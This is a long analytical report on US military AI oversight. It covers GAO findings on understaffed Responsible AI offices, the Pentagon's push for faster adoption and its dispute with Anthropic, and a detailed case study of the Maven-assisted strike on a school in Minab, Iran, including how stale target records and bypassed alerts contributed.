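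Military Times reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The council where officials discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Staff blamed other priorities and told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

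The staff shortage matters more for guidance and training than for examining the 378 projects in depth, which was never the three people's job and which even ten could not have done. It also affects the attack drone directly, because the senior officials have to confirm that any AI in it will be consistent with the 2022 plan. Nearly half of the plan's actions are incomplete, so some of the tools and procedures that would help them judge this may not exist.

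GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of the answers:

- Six had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

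The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because every weapon carries risks and a team that has identified some is ahead of one that hasn't looked. The third is more worrying, because monitoring is the only way to notice that an enemy has found a new way to trick the weapon. However, most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided how to monitor the weapon.

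Ten projects are too few to say much about the other 368. Even in a random sample, 3 out of 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and GAO did not choose these projects at random. It also relied on officials' own answers. The staffing figures are stronger evidence because they are counts for a whole office.

The department agreed to fill the staffing gap and give the council a charter. It had done neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after the report came out. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older AI recommendations, which suggests that the department has not always acted on recommendations it accepted.

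### The case for moving faster

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. It set a target of making new commercial AI models available to the military within 30 days of public release. It also created a board to remove barriers, with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

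He argues that delay also kills people. If an enemy can change its drones every few weeks, a defence that takes two years to approve may be obsolete when it arrives. While they wait, soldiers will keep using older weapons, which may be less accurate than the new one. If reviewers count only the accidents they prevent, and not the harm caused by delay, the review process will always appear worthwhile.

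The 30-day target is easier to justify for office software than for weapons. Thirty days is enough to run standard tests on a new model, but not to train operators, have an opposing team look for weaknesses, and repeat the tests after repairs. It is also unclear whether the new board could set aside Directive 3000.09. The directive is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, which goes through the deputy secretary.

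A memo that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 applies the same argument to defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* ("UAS" means unmanned aircraft systems) describes its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the defence. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. If an approving official has not answered after 30 days, the applicant must notify Hegseth's office.

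The memo does not change the rules for operational use or authorise anyone to compromise public safety, according to the release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

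It makes sense to count delay as a risk, and a rough calculation can weigh it against the benefit of a review. Suppose a base suffers a damaging drone attack every 200 days on average, and a new defence would stop half of them. Waiting 60 days for a review then means an average of 0.15 more damaging attacks. Suppose the review also has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down one friendly aircraft a year for three years. The review then saves an average of 0.15 aircraft, so it is worth the wait if losing an aircraft is worse than suffering one drone attack. The case for the review is much stronger at a base that expects one attack in ten years, where the same delay means fewer than 0.01 more attacks.

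The memo's incentives favor approval more than its principle does. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to a task force, and the published accounts mention no similar duty for one who approves. An overworked official will therefore find it easier to approve. The memo's best idea is the interim approval, which lets troops use a system that has tested well while the longer paperwork continues. Interim approvals would be safer if they always expired on a fixed date unless new evidence supported them, but the memo also allows approvals that are only conditional.

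### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also changed what the department means by Responsible AI. GAO reports that the department is now to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models the department was already using.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep the company's products out of defence work, and Anthropic sued.

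The department argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights. In its view, a commander cannot rely on a supplier who might withdraw a tool during an operation, and a company answers to its owners rather than to voters. The weak point in this argument is that the law sets few limits on autonomous weapons. Most of the limits are in a directive that the department can rewrite, so "any lawful use" permits a great deal. A supplier is an odd safeguard, but it knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and its refusal is one of the few checks that the defence secretary doesn't control.

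The administration has since extended its position beyond one company. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that the June memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that doubts its model is fit for a weapon can still say so but may lose its government business.

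### What Congress might add

Senators have proposed putting rules for military AI into law and creating a repository of incidents. Statutory rules would be harder to waive, because the January strategy's board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. A repository would help with failures too rare for one programme to notice. If five different weapons each mistook a civilian vehicle for a launcher once, each team might treat it as a freak event, but someone who saw all five reports could look for a common cause. The repository would work only if units recognised and reported the mistakes, which the veterans' hospitals could not do for their chat tools.

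Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote to the administration on September 21 with concerns that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. But the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a provision in the Senate committee's 2027 defence bill that would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with authority over operational tests. Hegseth has his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

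A command that both tests and uses weapons could learn quickly from failures, because the people who see a drone fail would also decide what to test next. But it would also be judging weapons it was set up to promote, so outside testers would matter more. The office that could provide them has lost half its staff.

The new command's future is uncertain. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department has set deadlines for the next steps. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support for the command in the annual defence bill was doubtful. The president could create the command without a new law, but some of the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need one.

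### Britain's broader policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. They cover all AI in defence, including software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The British government also opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

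The main practical difference is that the United States applies extra scrutiny to weapons that can choose targets by themselves, whereas Britain applies it according to the risk an AI project poses. The attack drone would get senior attention in either country. A program that lists buildings for a person to approve could also get it in Britain, but would probably not need senior approval under Directive 3000.09.

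## AI-assisted targeting and the strike on a school in Minab

The US military uses the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, but a commander decides whether to attack them. Maven therefore counts as decision support and probably doesn't need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. One of the buildings they hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

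The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. These officials agree that military records still described the school as part of a naval base, but they disagree on how much the software contributed.

### From an intelligence record to a strike

Palantir, a data analytics company, built Maven under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times, the system puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. It also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more modest role for Claude, scanning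 and summarising documents. He says planners using Maven can do hours or days of work in minutes.

His account and one in The New Indian Express suggest that a fixed site, such as a naval base, goes through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts identify the site from satellite images and other intelligence, and record in a database what it is.
2. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, adds the site to a target list that it has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list.
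3. Before a campaign, Maven brings together the information on each site and helps planners rank the targets and match them with weapons.
4. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists and lawyers review the proposed targets. Reviewers look again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and if something seems odd they can have software compare old and new satellite images.
5. A commander decides whether to strike.

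Target vetting, a further but optional step, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, quotes a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for the Iranian targets.

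### How the school stayed on the list

In 2013 the building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. Just Security describes other visible signs of a school, including a sports field on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters also documented the school's website in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard. This evidence is the firmest in the account because outsiders can examine the images and web pages themselves.

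The following account comes from officials. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and entered a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note did not reach the commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

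A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports that staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. In a separate letter, Kaine (2026), one of the 25, asked the Pentagon what formal procedure an analyst can use to question a target. The question matters because the analyst was right about this site and the strike still went ahead.

In July CNN reported that commanders had also bypassed a direct warning. According to a summary of the report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the target-development software showed alerts on records that needed rechecking. Much of the intelligence for the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and high-threat sites first, and had not reached many of the fixed ones. The Greek news site Sofokleous10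 (2026), also citing CNN, adds that a site with such an alert could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. CENTCOM declined to comment. The claim is less certain than the history of the building because it comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources. If true, it is the most serious failure, because people who could have stopped the strike had a relevant warning.

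CENTCOM's team for reducing harm to civilians might also have caught the mistake, but staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had left only one of its ten members. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the school site. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that CENTCOM later refilled a handful of the posts. A May evaluation of the wider civilian-harm programme by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of it and might be violating federal law, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. A full team could still have missed the school if it had trusted the same database, but its job was to identify nearby civilians, while the other reviewers were mainly confirming a military target.

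### An inquiry without a published report

The military seems to have known quickly that it was responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the normal damage assessment pointed to a US strike within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts usually go through all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace that stage.

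The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. The official said it had been delayed since then because failures going back years had to be examined. That may be true, but the command that carried out the strike still controls the report, and the investigator's independence is of limited use to the public if he cannot publish it.

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff of the plan. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, though the House version only to a committee. The Pentagon had announced no release date by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

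The Associated Press (2026) reported in July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the US government had not formally accepted blame. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Outlook India reports that the United States denies the mission's claims.

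Even the number of deaths is uncertain.

| Who gives the figure | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| US senators, citing reports | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

A UN communication in July gave "at least 168" as the total number of people killed. Some reports of 168 children killed may therefore have confused this total with the number of children, but no published source settles this.

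### How much the software contributed

All the published accounts describe people reviewing and approving targets, and none shows that an AI system chose the school and attacked it on its own. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and kept the target list. He argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. He also says the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already on a list.

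In a later investigation, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to the software. Its sources said that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. Some of these staff apparently expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir denies that its software caused the mistake. It says that the intelligence belongs to others, that the company was not responsible for finding flaws in it, and that nothing indicates that Maven itself failed.

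These accounts are more compatible than they appear in the headlines. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and software can recommend a site that has been on a list for years. But staff who thought Maven checked for old data had less reason to check for it themselves. If Palantir is right that Maven was never meant to do this, the company and the staff may each have been relying on the other to check. Patriot's developers had similarly relied on its crews.

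### Why an accuracy test would have missed the error

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. War on the Rocks reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These results predate the war, and War on the Rocks notes that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has changed since.

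The figures are a reason for caution about Maven's image recognition, but they don't measure the kind of error made in Minab, where the military's record was wrong about who used a building. An object recognition test measures whether the software can tell, for instance, a tank from a lorry.

Suppose a planning tool receives 1,000 records of supposed military sites, and 5 of those sites have become schools or clinics. Even if the tool reads and ranks every record perfectly, it will present 5 civilian buildings as targets. Raising its image recognition accuracy from 60% to 100% would help remove them only if the tool also compared new images of each site with its record. A test could even count the 5 mistakes as successes if its answer key came from the same database.

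The tool in this example passes verification but fails validation, because it does not show what is in the building today, which commanders need to know. The mathematical proofs for power grids had the same limitation, because they could not show that a sensor reading was true.

### Checking the records

A data-age check stops a record from going forward if the evidence behind it is too old. The result depends on which date the check uses. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab record several times after 2019, so a rule requiring a recent review might have let it through. A limit on the age of the newest image behind the classification would have stopped it, because the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

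An image from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the play area, so newer pictures alone would not have been enough. Someone also had to look at the image and ask whether the site was still military. A cross-check between databases would help because it searches for information that contradicts the record.

| Check | What it compares | Likely result for Minab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
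| Accuracy test | Software's labels and known objects in test images | No warning | Does not test the records |
| Date of last review | Latest review and today's date | Probably no warning | A review can repeat an old mistake |
| Age of evidence | Newest image used and today's date | Warning | Also flags many correct records |
| Other intelligence databases | Classification and analysts' notes on the same place | Warning from 2019 | Needs links between the systems |
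| Public sources | Classification and maps, websites or business listings | Warning | An enemy can plant false information |

If CNN's sources are right, the military already had an age check and it worked. Its weakness was probably the one in the table, that when much of the intelligence is more than ten years old, alerts are common and most concern sites that haven't changed. Suppose 500 of 1,000 records had an alert and 5 of those records were wrong. A commander who looked into 20 alerts would have about an 82% chance of finding no errors, and might reasonably start to see the alerts as a formality. Nurses faced a similar problem with the sepsis alarm.

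A contradiction is much stronger evidence than an old date. A note that the site looks like a school is a reason to stop and check, even if the commander has 499 other alerts. The military could use the age alert to trigger an automatic search for contradictions, and hold back any site with a contradiction until a named person has resolved it in writing.

Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. It makes sense to leave the decision to a person, because if the software automatically rejected every target listed as a school, an enemy who knew this could list missile stores as schools. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools in its attacks. Sending such cases to an analyst would delay an attack on a disguised missile store but wouldn't rule it out.

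### Minutes per target

The time available to review each target is simple to estimate:

**time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets**

The number of people who reviewed the opening targets is not public, so the figures below are illustrative and assume 1,000 targets, 12-hour shifts, and one reviewer per target. The last column uses a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions per hour, which intelligence officials have set for Maven.

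| Reviewers | One day | Three days | At 1,000 decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 22 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | 3 minutes |

The first two rows match the size of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team after the cuts (one person) and before them (ten). One person could not have usefully reviewed 1,000 sites, while ten could have glanced at each one. If two people had to review every target, each would have half as long to spend on it.

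A basic check would have needed few people. If comparing an old satellite image with a new one takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 sites takes 167 hours, or one day's work for 14 people. Even at an hour per site, 28 people could finish in three days. Officials told Bloomberg that the collapse of negotiations squeezed the work into a matter of days, while the senators say the administration had spent weeks planning the war. On either account, staff seem to have had time for the ten-minute check, if CENTCOM had recent images and people trained to read them.

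More time helps only if the reviewers have new information to examine. The officials Bloomberg interviewed said confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. As with Patriot's linked batteries, extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same wrong record.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined how people treat a computer's advice, in an experiment where 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment does not show what share of errors a trained targeting officer would catch. But it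 raises the possibility that a short introductory course on AI makes over-reliance worse, which would matter to a military that is introducing Maven in every branch.

### The commanders' case for speed

Cooper says that AI helps his staff get through large amounts of information quickly, while people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets in a campaign that reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Speed matters because a missile launcher can fire and drive away during a slow review, and the people it fires on may die. Hitting many sites at once also gives an enemy less chance to move equipment and people out of them.

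Albergotti compares AI in targeting with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though individual crashes get a lot of attention. He also sees a danger in the comparison, because automation increases the number of strikes. If AI halved the error rate from 1 in 500 strikes to 1 in 1,000, but the military carried out three times as many strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by half.

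The argument for speed is strong for launchers and much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place since at least 2013. CENTCOM could have attacked the other targets on the first day and delayed strikes on fixed sites with unresolved alerts. It would have lost some surprise at those sites, and some of the people or equipment inside might have left. That would be a military disadvantage, possibly a serious one for a headquarters full of senior officers. But it is hard to see why a day's delay would have been unacceptable for a building listed in records as part of a local naval base.

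Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Faster software therefore worsens a shortage of people to check targets that existed before the software did.

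### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. In October it held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some allies.

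These changes address the right problem, since they target errors in the records, but they leave a large gap. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to make sure that corrections reach them. That step failed after the analyst's note in 2019. If a database is left uncorrected, another program that reads it could propose the same building again.

There are no public figures for how many outdated records the new functions catch. The military could measure this by testing Maven on old records of buildings that have since become schools, clinics or homes, mixed with records of sites that haven't changed. If Maven caught 300 changed sites without a miss, the rule of three would support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Testers could also switch off the new flags for some records without telling the reviewers, then count how many errors the reviewers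 still find. If that number fell over the months, the reviewers would be relying on Maven to find the errors again. The Pentagon's independent test office could run such a study, but it has half its former staff and may struggle to do so.

A better detector will help only if commanders also act on its alerts. According to CNN, the old alerts were correct about Minab, but senior commanders went ahead with the strike anyway. The published descriptions of the new procedures do not make clear whether a commander in a hurry can still proceed despite an alert.
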